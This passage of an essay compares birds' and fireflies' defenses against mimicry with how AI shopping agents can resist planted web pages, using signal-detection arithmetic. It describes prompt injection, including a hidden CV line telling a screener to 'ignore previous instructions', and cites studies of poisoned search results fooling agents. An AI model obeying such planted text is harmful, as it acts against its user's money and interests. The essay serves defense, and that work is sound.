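# What animals' defenses against deceptive signals suggest for AI agents

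## Deceptive signals in nature and adversarial content for AI agents

Many animals survive by misleading other animals. The common cuckoo lays eggs that resemble those of the small birds that will hatch them, and harmless flies have the yellow and black bands of wasps. The deceived animals have evolved defenses. Some inspect their eggs, some taste a doubtful insect before swallowing it, and some attack rivals that bluff. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person by reading text and acting on it, now face a comparable problem. They read web pages, messages and the output of other software, and anyone who can add text to these sources can try to mislead them.

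### Signals, cues and deception

A sender produces a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count as signals only traits that natural selection has shaped or kept because they convey information to others. A cue also conveys information but did not evolve to do so. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, gives the example of a mouse rustling in the grass, which reveals its location to a nearby owl, to the mouse's detriment.

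In everyday speech deception implies an intention to mislead. Biologists often use a functional definition, which leaves minds out. For Searcy and Nowicki, deception occurs when a receiver registers something Y from a sender, responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. The benefit to the sender separates deception from error: a bird that calls in alarm at a falling leaf, and gains nothing by it, has made a mistake. A deceptive signal, then, leads the receiver to act against its own interest and to the sender's benefit, whether or not anyone intends it. The genuine thing is the original and its imitation is the mimic. (Biologists call the original the "model", a word that has another use in AI.)

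The functional definition of deception, which does not require intent, suits AI agents well. A buyer loses the same amount whether a seller writes a false review on purpose or uses software that has settled by trial and error on whatever wording sells.

### Manipulation or information

Until the 1970s, students of animal behavior largely treated signals as shared information. They thought a rival could learn from a threat display what the displaying animal was likely to do, and that both animals benefited. In a 1978 chapter, "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?", Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected that natural selection favors whatever helps an individual's own survival and reproduction, so cooperation between sender and receiver needs a special explanation. They proposed that senders signal to get receivers to do things that benefit the sender. "If information is shared at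 all it is likely to be false information," they wrote (quoted in Searcy and Nowicki). The ethologist Robert Hinde replied in 1981 that they had attacked a straw man. He argued that his colleagues had stressed displays by animals torn between attack and retreat, and that such an animal cannot announce its next move because it cannot predict it.

The 1978 chapter gave the receiver only a small role. In *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) gave it a larger one, which they called mind-reading, in which receivers pick up signs that predict what another animal will do. Manipulation often exploits this ability, because an animal whose senses have become tuned to certain signs offers a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They expected an arms race where interests conflict, with senders exaggerating and receivers growing more skeptical, and signals that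 are as inconspicuous and take as little effort as possible where interests coincide. Hurd points to poisonous animals as an exception, since they advertise themselves conspicuously to predators although both sides gain when the predator stays away. The older dispute also continues. According to *A primer on animal communication* (2013), some biologists would still drop the concept of information or reduce its role.

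The manipulation view also did not explain why receivers respond at all. If a signal carried nothing useful on average, selection would favor receivers that ignored it, senders would gain nothing by producing it, and it would disappear. Signals that persist must therefore benefit receivers on average, even if some of them are false. Hurd compares this to a city where 5 percent of $20 bills are counterfeit. People would still accept the bills, but each would buy only $19 worth of goods.

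The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example based on fireflies that imitate the mating flash of another species and eat those that approach. Suppose an area holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. If only mates flash, a flash always means a mate. Once predators flash too, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Whether to approach then depends on how the value of mating compares with the risk of death.

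Prey that have adjusted to these odds no longer hold a false belief, so the flash may no longer deceive them. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis think it doesn't, and Hurd has argued for calling such signals ambiguous. Under the functional definition, the flash is still deceptive because the prey responds as it would to a mate and the predator gets a meal, but the choice of term doesn't change the odds the receiver faces.

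The argument that responding to signals is beneficial on average depends on selection having had time to work, because fireflies that misjudge the odds of deception leave fewer offspring. But an AI agent that misjudges them may keep doing so until its developers retrain it or change the program around it, so its current level of trust may be far from the level that gives good results.

### What an AI agent reads

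An AI agent consists of a language model, a system trained to continue text, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as web search, email or a payment service. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there until it produces a final answer. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLSD* that every step merges the task, the history of the work and the tool results into one context. Labels can show where each part came from, but the model must still judge from the meaning of the text which parts carry authority.

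Other software can keep instructions and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can set up a database so that nothing a customer types into a form will ever run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can lower the risk of prompt injection by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither measure creates a firm boundary. David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely, and advises designers to limit what an agent can do after it has read text from strangers.

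The remark about the key to another's nervous system applies to this design. An agent is useful because it responds to what it reads, and a hostile writer exploits that same responsiveness.

A small office might ask a purchasing agent to buy a coffee machine for at most $200. The agent searches the web, opens sellers' pages and reviews, compares a few machines and places an order. Its senders are the sellers, the reviewers and anyone else who can publish where it looks. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected search results for 225 real products. At least 52.4 percent of the top-ranked pages carried user-generated content, so outsiders could have written on them.

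The agent can err in two ways. A false alarm is the rejection of something genuine, such as a good machine whose honest page looked suspicious, and a miss is the acceptance of something deceptive, such as a machine that exists only in invented reviews. The agent's acceptance threshold is the degree of suspicion above which it rejects a page. The best threshold depends partly on the base rate, the share of all signals the agent meets that are deceptive. The agent can also verify a signal by testing it before acting on it, which can take time or effort or involve risk. For example, it might look up a claimed award on the website of the body that grants it.

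### Three kinds of adversarial content

Adversarial content is text, images or data that someone places where an AI agent will read them, to make it act against its user's interest. False claims are the kind closest to animal mimicry. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. In March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and put fabricated expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it on the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Such pages can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, because the agent draws its own conclusion from the false evidence.

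Other content is disguised as an instruction for the agent. This is called prompt injection. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A seller could hide a similar line in the description of a coffee machine.

A page can also exploit a model's biases through presentation, without false statements or instructions. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models two matched products and added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time, and used the premium at that point to measure the sentence's strength. In each of six conditions, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, but the premiums ranged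 from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Some of the sentences would be useful information if true, such as a claim that 10,000 customers had chosen the product, while others add no information. For example, saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product is equivalent to saying that one in ten returns it, but the first wording commanded one of the largest premiums over the second. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current figures may differ.

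Position on the page also matters. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents picked products from the top half of the display 77 percent of the time. In biology, a sensory trap is a signal that works by triggering a response the receiver evolved or learned for something else.

A model that resists crude instructions planted by an attacker can still be misled by false evidence. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted material in the search results of 13 models answering 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often the models recommended the attacker's product or service. Instructions hidden in parts of a page that a browser does not display succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. False statements of fact hidden in the same places succeeded 2.4 percent of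 the time. The rate rose to 24.8 percent when three apparently independent sources agreed on the false claim, and to 37.2 percent when a chain of citations backed a forged authority. However, the researchers wrote their instructions in advance, and an attacker who studied a model's defenses and adapted the instructions to them might succeed more often.

### The same task with and without planted pages

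The effect of planted material is clearest when an agent does the same task with and without it. Bi and colleagues built a closed test environment from 72,039 real web pages and gave ten agents 120 shopping questions to answer in it. Agents had up to ten rounds to run searches, which returned page titles and addresses, and to open pages. Each question came in a clean version and in three versions with 770 planted pages promoting fabricated brands. The planted versions used the same brand and false claim and differed only in presentation.

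The researchers counted an agent as fooled if it saw planted material about a fake brand and then recommended that brand, even weakly. They ran the test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that urged caution about planted evidence. The results below are averages over the ten agents.

| How the planted pages present the claim | Fooled, ordinary prompt | Fooled, cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
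| Bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post | 43% | 29% |
| Woven into a guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| Backed by apparent ratings, certificates and reports | 51% | 39% |

The warning helped some agents far more than others. With it, Kimi-K3 fell for 10.9 percent of the bare assertions, while GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 33.3 percent. The warning also meant more work for the agents, which on average made 1.82 more searches or page visits per question and processed 24.5 percent more text.

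Caution made the agents check more, but most cautious runs still included no check. The share of runs in which an agent sought out and opened independent evidence about the fake brand rose from about 2 to about 17 percent. That share was the same for crude and well-supported fakes, so less checking does not explain why the well-supported ones succeeded more often. An agent accepted the brand and then checked it in only 23 cautious runs, too few to tell how well a late check works.

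The clean version gives a rough idea of how much caution harms an agent's answers when there is no deception. A second AI model scored the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 2, and on clean pages the warning lowered the score slightly for five agents, raised it for four and left one unchanged. The experiment did not count false alarms directly, but Chen and colleagues came closer to doing so in a side test about installing add-ons for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no planted page had fooled in their main test, turned down a genuine add-on system in 8 of 10 clean cases. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

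Paired tests on other tasks have found other losses. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) put one false article at the top of the search results in an invented world, and the accuracy of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. The model made 6.61 tool calls per question, barely more than the 6.45 it made without the article. The accuracy of a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98 to 93 percent, so the correct answers could still be found. Golinelli and colleagues planted decoys in computer-security puzzles. Agents that still solved a puzzle typically needed about 20 more turns, extra work that accuracy alone would not measure.

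### Animal deception in AI research

AI researchers have already borrowed from this part of biology, mostly to describe AI systems that deceive. Boyuan Chen, Sitong Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, take their definition from the study of animal signals and cite the 1984 chapter on mind-reading. The AI system is the sender, and its signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. Like biologists, they leave out intention, but their definition still requires the sender to have beliefs, because it compares them with the receiver's.

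Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a ranking of animal deception by complexity. A stick insect deceives by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. Some primates and crows appear to act on what another animal will believe. Smith et al. want detectors for this last, strategic kind of deception in AIs, but argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic.

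Both works are about detecting a dishonest sender. The purchasing agent poses the opposite problem because it is the receiver. Researchers have seldom used animal receivers as a guide to designing artificial ones.

### When a defense carries over

Whether an animal's defense would help the purchasing agent depends first on how much the receiver loses from each kind of error. A false alarm may leave the office with a slightly worse or more expensive coffee machine. A miss may cost it the full $200, or much more if the agent has given the office's card details to a fraudster. An animal whose losses from the two errors have a different ratio will have evolved a different degree of suspicion, so an agent that copied its behavior would be too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

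The sender's gain also determines how much effort deception is worth. A bluffing animal risks injury or death in each encounter, but someone who plants deceptive web pages can publish hundreds at little cost, profit if a few succeed, and start again under another name.

Finally, each defense depends on a condition that holds in nature. A signature, a feature that identifies one individual or source, protects the receiver only while it is hard to copy. A costly signal is believable because faking it would leave a dishonest sender worse off, so it fails wherever dishonest senders can fake it without that loss. If a defense's condition does not hold on the web, the agent's designers have to create it or do without the defense.

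## Reed warblers and cuckoo eggs: how suspicious to be

The reed warbler is a small brown bird that breeds in reed beds across Europe and usually lays about four eggs. It is one of the hosts of the common cuckoo, a brood parasite, which leaves its young for other birds to raise. A female cuckoo usually removes one egg from the warblers' nest and lays one of her own there. Soon after the cuckoo chick hatches, it pushes the remaining eggs or chicks out of the nest, so warblers that fail to detect the cuckoo's egg lose their whole brood.

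Reed warblers can throw out a suspicious egg, or desert the nest and build another. But the cuckoos that specialize in reed warblers lay speckled greenish eggs much like the warblers' own, and a warbler's own eggs differ somewhat from one another. A bird that rejects every odd egg will sometimes throw out one of its own, which is a false alarm. Even when a warbler correctly rejects a cuckoo egg, it can lose some of its own eggs. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports on experiments with model cuckoo eggs in the warblers' nests. In 1985 and 1986, warblers that threw out the model also damaged or removed at least one of their own eggs in 8 of 17 cases.

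### The threshold rule

Cuckoo eggs and reed warbler eggs overlap in appearance, so no acceptance threshold prevents both false alarms (rejecting a warbler egg) and misses (accepting a cuckoo egg). A stricter threshold causes more false alarms, and a more lenient one causes more misses. Signal detection theory gives the threshold with the lowest average loss.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and q the probability that an egg is a cuckoo's, given how it looks. Rejecting the egg is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so it loses (1 − q) × F on average. Accepting it loses q × M on average. Rejection is the better choice when the second loss is larger than the first, which is the case when

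q / (1 − q) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the egg is a cuckoo's. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the bird looked at the egg, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. Here p is the base rate, and L is how many times likelier a cuckoo egg is than a warbler egg to look like this one. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule:

reject when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

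The rarer cuckoo eggs are, the stronger the evidence a warbler needs before rejecting an egg benefits it on average. It also needs stronger evidence if false alarms (rejecting its own eggs) do more harm or if misses (accepting cuckoo eggs) do less.

Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, gives numbers for a clutch of four. The cuckoo has taken one egg, so three are left to save, and throwing out a cuckoo egg breaks 0.3 of the warbler's own eggs on average. A correct rejection therefore saves 2.7 eggs, while a false alarm loses one. If cuckoos parasitize 1 percent of nests, L must exceed 99 × (1 / 2.7), or about 37. Warblers at one site rejected 19 percent of mimetic eggs, those that resemble their own. For L to reach 37 at that rejection rate, they could throw out an egg of their own in at most about 0.5 percent of unparasitized nests.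 A bird that errs more often does better to accept every egg. If cuckoos parasitize 24 percent of nests, the same calculation allows an error rate of about 16 percent.

In a fuller calculation in 1996, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik estimated that warblers should accept mimetic eggs unless cuckoos parasitize more than a threshold somewhere between 19 and 41 percent of nests. Cuckoos rarely parasitize that many, so a warbler that raises a cuckoo may have followed the best available policy and been unlucky.

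In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve applied this reasoning to how animals recognize relatives, nest-mates and mates, in six models of acceptance thresholds. Some describe a guard, such as a bee at the entrance to a hive, that must accept or reject whoever arrives. Others describe a searcher, such as a female looking for a mate, that can reject one candidate and go on to the next. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the papers that cite this work; Reeve was among the reviewers. Of 45 papers that tested a prediction from the models, 79.5 percent agreed with it, 11.4 percent agreed in part and 9.1 percent disagreed. In one of the studies listed, honeybees admitted both nest-mates and strangers more often when nectar was plentiful and robbery did the hive less harm. But about three quarters of the tests concerned a guard that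 meets visitors at a fixed rate, and none concerned an animal that searches repeatedly.

Animals can also use different evidence from what the models assume. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes several hosts, including the great reed warbler, that tend to reject eggs browner than their own but accept eggs that are equally different but bluer. Biologists had long supposed that a host rejects any egg whose overall difference from a mental template is large enough. The threshold rule can accommodate the hosts' response to color because L depends on how often a feature occurs in deceptive and in genuine signals, so an unusual feature is weak evidence of deception if deceptive signals seldom have it.

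### Thirty years at Wicken Fen

Researchers found that reed warblers' suspicion changed with the base rate of parasitism at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England. Thorogood and Davies report that cuckoos parasitized 24 percent of reed warbler nests there in 1985 and 1 percent in 2012. To measure the warblers' defenses, researchers placed a stuffed or wooden cuckoo at the rim of a nest and counted the warblers' alarm calls and bill snaps. In other nests, they placed a painted resin egg and checked whether it was still there six days after the clutch was complete.

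According to the paper's abstract, the share of pairs that mobbed the cuckoo fell from 90 to 38 percent over the period, and the share that rejected non-mimetic eggs fell from 61 to 11 percent. The paper's table of counts gives higher rejection rates, 31 of 42 eggs in 1985–86 and 11 of 59 in 2012, but the drop is about as large. The warblers mobbed stuffed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive.

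The decline was too fast for genetic change alone to explain, so Thorogood and Davies attribute it mainly to individual birds adjusting their behavior. Warblers were more likely to reject an egg that did not resemble their own when cuckoos were parasitizing more of the surrounding nests at the time of laying. This relationship appears in data pooled from years with very different numbers of cuckoos. In the 1985–86 data alone, the trend was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

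Lindholm found evidence for flexible thresholds by comparing places. At four British sites, warblers rejected fewer model eggs where cuckoos parasitized fewer nests. Large genetic differences between these warblers are unlikely, because the birds move freely between sites. At a Welsh lake with no parasitism, some warblers pecked a model egg up to 100 times in half an hour and then incubated it anyway, which suggests that they had recognized it as foreign. Birds at the lake were more likely to reject one of their own eggs that Lindholm had painted brown, which looked foreign but was easier to break than the solid models. They could apparently tell that an egg was wrong and still accept it if rejecting it took too much effort for the risk of parasitism.

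How warblers estimate the base rate is less clear. Hauber, Moskát and Bán showed in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs* that great reed warblers can change their threshold while laying a single clutch. The birds usually accepted a fairly good imitation of their own eggs, but rejected such imitations more often after an obviously foreign egg had appeared in the nest.

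Seeing a cuckoo has made warblers more likely to reject eggs in some studies but not in others. At Wicken Fen in 1985–86, reed warblers rejected 9 of 23 mimetic eggs when researchers had first shown them a model cuckoo at the nest, and 1 of 25 when they had seen no cuckoo there. The effect had disappeared by 1997. Lindholm showed stuffed cuckoos and played cuckoo calls at the Welsh lake without raising the rejection rate. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* reports, from video of 70 great reed warbler nests, that seeing a real cuckoo, even repeatedly, did not make the birds more likely to reject its egg. Many cuckoo visits do not end in parasitism, so a sighting may be too unreliable to act on. Reed warblers also learn about cuckoos from neighbors that mob cuckoos.

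### When more danger calls for less caution

The threshold rule treats each decision as if it were the only one. An animal that flees from a possible predator today must still eat tomorrow, when predators may be just as common. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for this reason, the best receiver can be less cautious when there is more danger, which is the opposite of the rule's best-known prediction.

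Their model animal must build up ten units of reserves to reproduce. In each period it sees or hears an uncertain sign of a predator, then either forages or flees. It uses one unit per period and gains two by foraging. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out. As the probability of a predator rose from 5 to 10 to 20 percent, the animal did best by requiring a stronger sign of danger before fleeing.

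The reversal occurs because more predators also change how much the animal loses from each kind of error. With five units of reserves and a 10 percent chance of a predator, the animal's probability of eventually reproducing is 0.904 if it forages safely and 0.856 if it flees. A false alarm lowers that probability by 0.049, and a miss, which is fatal, lowers it by 0.856. Under the threshold rule, the animal should flee when L exceeds 9 × (0.049 / 0.856), or about 0.51. If these losses stayed the same and predators became twice as common, the threshold would fall to about 0.23, and the animal should flee at weaker signs. But an animal that survives this period now faces more danger in every later one, so it loses less by dying now. It must also make up any missed meal under the same increased danger, so a false alarm does more harm. In the model, F / M rises by a larger factor than (1 − p)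 / p falls, so the threshold goes up.

This result depends on several conditions. The danger has to persist, because an animal that expects predators to leave soon should wait. Fleeing also has to use up reserves that the animal must replace. Otherwise, Trimmer and colleagues note, the ordinary prediction would return. When they added a risk of death that the animal could not influence, such as disease, the best policy became more cautious as predators increased, up to a point, and then became bolder.

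Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed models of repeated encounters, including models of choosing prey and mates, predators that imitate something attractive, and help for relatives. They found that a higher chance of a bad outcome could either raise or lower acceptance. It raised acceptance only when the outcome was bad compared with the alternatives, not harmful in itself. For example, some of the insects a bird hunts may contain too little food to be worth catching. If these become more common, the bird can expect less from searching further, so it should take more of the insects it is unsure about. If the insects are poisonous instead, an increase in their numbers doesn't give the bird this reason to accept more.

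Male fireflies that risk approaching predatory females differ from Trimmer's foraging animal. Suppose a male who ignores a flash loses one chance to mate but no reserves, and each flash brings a 5 percent chance of dying from some other cause. Suppose also that 60 percent of real females' flashes look clearly genuine, as do 20 percent of predators' flashes. If predators make 2 percent of the flashes, a male who approaches every flash can expect 14 matings in his life, and one who approaches only those that look clearly genuine can expect about 11. If predators make 10 percent, the figures are 6 and about 7.7. More danger favors more caution in this case, even though it also worsens the male's future, because refusing a flash does not force him to take a greater risk later.

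Male fireflies in the wild behave cautiously. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, watched predatory females in a Mexican forest answer the flashes of males of another species. The females caught a male in only 9 of 92 observations. The males often hovered within a meter of them, exchanging flashes for several minutes without coming closer, but flew directly to females of their own species. The researchers did not compare places with many and few predators, so their results do not show whether males are more cautious where the danger is greater.

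An AI agent can face either situation, depending on its task and what its instructions allow. When searches are limited, as in the shopping tests by Bi and colleagues, an agent that rejects every doubtful page may run out of searches, much as Trimmer's animal runs out of reserves. If most pages about coffee machines are unreliable, the next page will probably be no better, and the agent may do best to read the one it has.

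Payment is different as long as the purchasing agent is allowed to return without buying a machine. Sending $200 to a fraudster is worse than buying nothing, so an increase in fraud gives the agent no reason to pay more readily. An agent that must buy something by the end of the day loses this protection. Its designers can restore it by accepting "no purchase" as a result.

### False alarms when hostile pages are rare

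Suppose the office's purchasing agent uses a detector that catches 95 percent of pages containing prompt injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, a million pages include 100 hostile ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless pages, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, and the prior odds against a page being hostile are 9,999 to 1. By the threshold rule, blocking a flagged page is therefore worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss would cost the office $200, losing a harmless page must cost less than about $1.90.

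The base rate on the real web may be lower still. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, only about one in 1,300 of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct, and a miss would have to be about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on a flag.

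Their search also produced many false alarms. Of the 20,350 pages that matched the phrases, slightly more than half were harmless. Many of these were tutorials, documentation or news articles that discussed prompt injection. Google scanned the same archive for an April 2026 report and also found that most simple matches were harmless. It used an AI model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and then people reviewed the results.

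About half the pages that Khodayari's phrase search flagged were false alarms, which is very precise for such a rare target. The search wrongly matched only about one harmless page in 112,000, a false-alarm rate roughly a thousand times lower than that of the detector in the example. It achieved this by looking only for known wordings, so the number of injections it missed is unknown, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing other words.

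The rate of one in 124,000 is therefore only a starting point for estimating how much deception an agent will meet. It leaves out injections in unfamiliar wording and all pages that mislead through false claims alone. The archive also lacks most social media. And a shopping agent reads pages that rank highly in product searches, where deception is more profitable, rather than random pages.

But many of the confirmed injections would do a buyer little harm. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 from the archive and two other sources. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and roughly 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

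The 9,676 pages with injections came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the search. An agent that finds one injection on a site should therefore expect more there, and can raise its estimate of p for that site without becoming suspicious of the rest of the web. A great reed warbler makes a similar adjustment when an obviously foreign egg appears in its nest.

The average loss from a missed injection also depends on how often the agent obeys it. Khodayari and colleagues gave pages with injections to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed up to 8 percent of the injections when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the format preserved the page's structure, which helps a model identify where text came from. If an agent obeys 1 percent of injections and would lose $200 each time, the average loss is $2 per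 hostile page that gets through. On these figures, changing the page format may help more than a stricter detector, and it does not block any honest pages.

Models can also reject too much without a separate detector. In the small test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected too many genuine add-ons. An agent that treated sellers the same way would be useless for most purchases, no matter how few frauds it accepted.

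### Separate thresholds for reading and paying

The threshold rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which differs from one action to another, so a single level of suspicion for everything an agent does will be wrong for most of its actions. Warblers' suspicion also varies between defenses. In 2012, with 1 percent of nests parasitized, 38 percent of pairs at Wicken Fen mobbed a cuckoo, but far fewer rejected a non-mimetic egg. Thorogood and Davies estimated that nearly all pairs would mob once cuckoos parasitized at least 48 percent of nests, and that nearly all would reject such eggs at 62 percent.

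The rule is easiest for an agent to apply in its earlier form, without p. Rejecting a page is worthwhile when the probability that it is hostile exceeds F / (F + M). The values of F and M in the table below are invented for the coffee-machine task. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, as before, a page flagged by the imaginary detector has a 0.94 percent chance of being hostile.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Reject above | Flagged page |
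|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reading the page | $0.10 | $1 | 9.1% | Continue |
| Add its product to a shortlist | $0.50 | $20 | 2.4% | Continue |
| Pay the seller $200 | $1 | $200 | 0.5% | Stop and ask the user |

The same flag justifies stopping a payment but not closing the page. In the last row, a false alarm does little harm because the agent only asks someone in the office to confirm the purchase, which takes a minute. With the table's values, a flag justifies stopping a payment wherever more than about one in 19,000 sellers' pages is hostile.

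This arrangement separates recognition from action, as the warblers at the Welsh lake appeared to do when they pecked at an egg and then kept it. In software, a detector can attach its estimate to a page and let each tool apply its own threshold. A detector that deletes suspicious pages applies one threshold to everything and discards information the payment tool could use.

Separate thresholds help only if reading a page cannot change the threshold for paying. A page that was safe to read stays in the agent's context and can influence a payment ten steps later. If the language model decides whether a payment needs confirmation, a hostile page may contain text meant to persuade it that no confirmation is needed, so ordinary program code should make that decision. A rule that requires a person to approve every payment to a new seller works whatever the model has read.

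### Attackers who choose when to strike

So far we have treated p as a fixed property of the web, like the share of nests that cuckoos parasitize in a given year. But attackers can choose where, when and how to attack. The programmer Simon Willison argues that in security a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the attacks that still work and needs only one.

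Simple arithmetic supports Willison. If each version of an injection has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the detector, an attacker who writes 14 versions has about an even chance that at least one gets through. If the detector catches 99 percent, the attacker needs about 69 versions, which software can produce in minutes. Once a version works, the attacker can reuse it, and the detector's average success rate no longer predicts how often it will stop that attack.

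Repeated testing by an attacker also makes a clean result from a detector less informative. In the earlier example, an unflagged page has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, so a clean result cuts the odds that the page is hostile by a factor of about 20. If the attacker has already tested the page on the same detector, a clean result is no evidence that the page is safe, because every page that attacker publishes will pass.

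The objection is weaker for the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them, which suggests that most of their writers were copying one another rather than searching for gaps in a particular defense. Google also found little sophistication. For pages like these, p is much like a natural base rate that changes slowly, and a filter with a low false-alarm rate is useful.

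That may not last. Google counted 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left behind.

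If attackers weigh costs against gains, p depends partly on the defense. An attack is worth attempting when its chance of success times the gain exceeds its cost. Publishing a page costs so little that attacks may be profitable even against a good detector. A spending limit or a required confirmation reduces the victim's loss, which lowers M, and the attacker's gain, which gives attackers less reason to try. This holds even if the designer's estimate of p is badly wrong. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, designers should therefore limit the possible loss first and use detectors only as a supplement.

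Attackers can also try to change the receiver's threshold. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe how great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that throw out cuckoo eggs, after which the magpies accept more of them. Someone attacking an AI agent could similarly make caution a nuisance by filling harmless pages with phrases that set off the agent's detector, until the office staff got tired of the interruptions and made the detector less sensitive.

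An attacker could also wait for a quiet period. At Wicken Fen in 2012, after cuckoo numbers had fallen for decades, warblers rejected 1 of 14 mimetic eggs if they had seen a model cuckoo at the nest and 3 of 26 if they had not. Thorogood and Davies point out that hosts that drop their defenses become vulnerable if parasites return. Even so, a small proportion of reed warblers still attack cuckoos or reject foreign eggs at sites with no parasitism. Designers can give an agent a stronger minimum defense by letting its threshold for reading change with recent experience while fixing its threshold for payments in advance.

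## Egg signatures: making the genuine signal hard to copy

A reed warbler that moves its acceptance threshold trades one kind of error for the other. It can reduce both only if foreign eggs differ more from its own. Parasites' eggs evolve to resemble the host's, so the host can increase the difference only by evolving different eggs itself. In several African species, each female lays eggs with her own color and pattern, which biologists call an egg signature. A parasitic egg that matches one female's clutch then looks wrong in most other nests.

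### Consistent clutches and distinct females

Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa, suggested in 1918 that parasites would find it harder to fool many females if each female's eggs looked different from other females' eggs. Later biologists added that each female's own eggs should look alike. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021) explain what each property contributes in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*. Distinctiveness between females reduces misses because a parasitic egg seldom resembles the host's eggs. Consistency within a clutch also reduces misses, because a foreign egg stands out among uniform ones, and it reduces false alarms, because the female has no odd egg of her own to throw out.

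Both properties affect L, the likelihood ratio in the threshold rule. If a female's own eggs hardly vary, an egg that looks different is much more likely to be a parasite's than hers, so L is high for that egg. If eggs differ widely between females, a parasite's egg rarely matches the host's, so L is low for an egg that does match.

Few species lay eggs that both differ greatly between females and match closely within a clutch. Caves and colleagues compared warblers and weavers from southern Zambia and found that species with more variation between females had less consistent clutches. This was true even of species without parasites, so the pattern may come partly from how birds color their eggs. A process that produces random differences between females may also produce differences within a clutch.

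A species' eggs can become more distinctive without a wider range of colors or markings. Suppose eggs are either pale or dark and have either small or large spots. If dark eggs always have large spots and pale eggs always have small ones, there are only two kinds of egg, and a parasite that matches the shade also matches the spots. If the traits vary independently, there are four kinds. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (Caves, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) measured nine egg traits in 22 species and found that hosts combined them less predictably than related species without parasites. Greater variation in each single trait explained little of the difference.

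### Near-perfect forgeries in drongo nests

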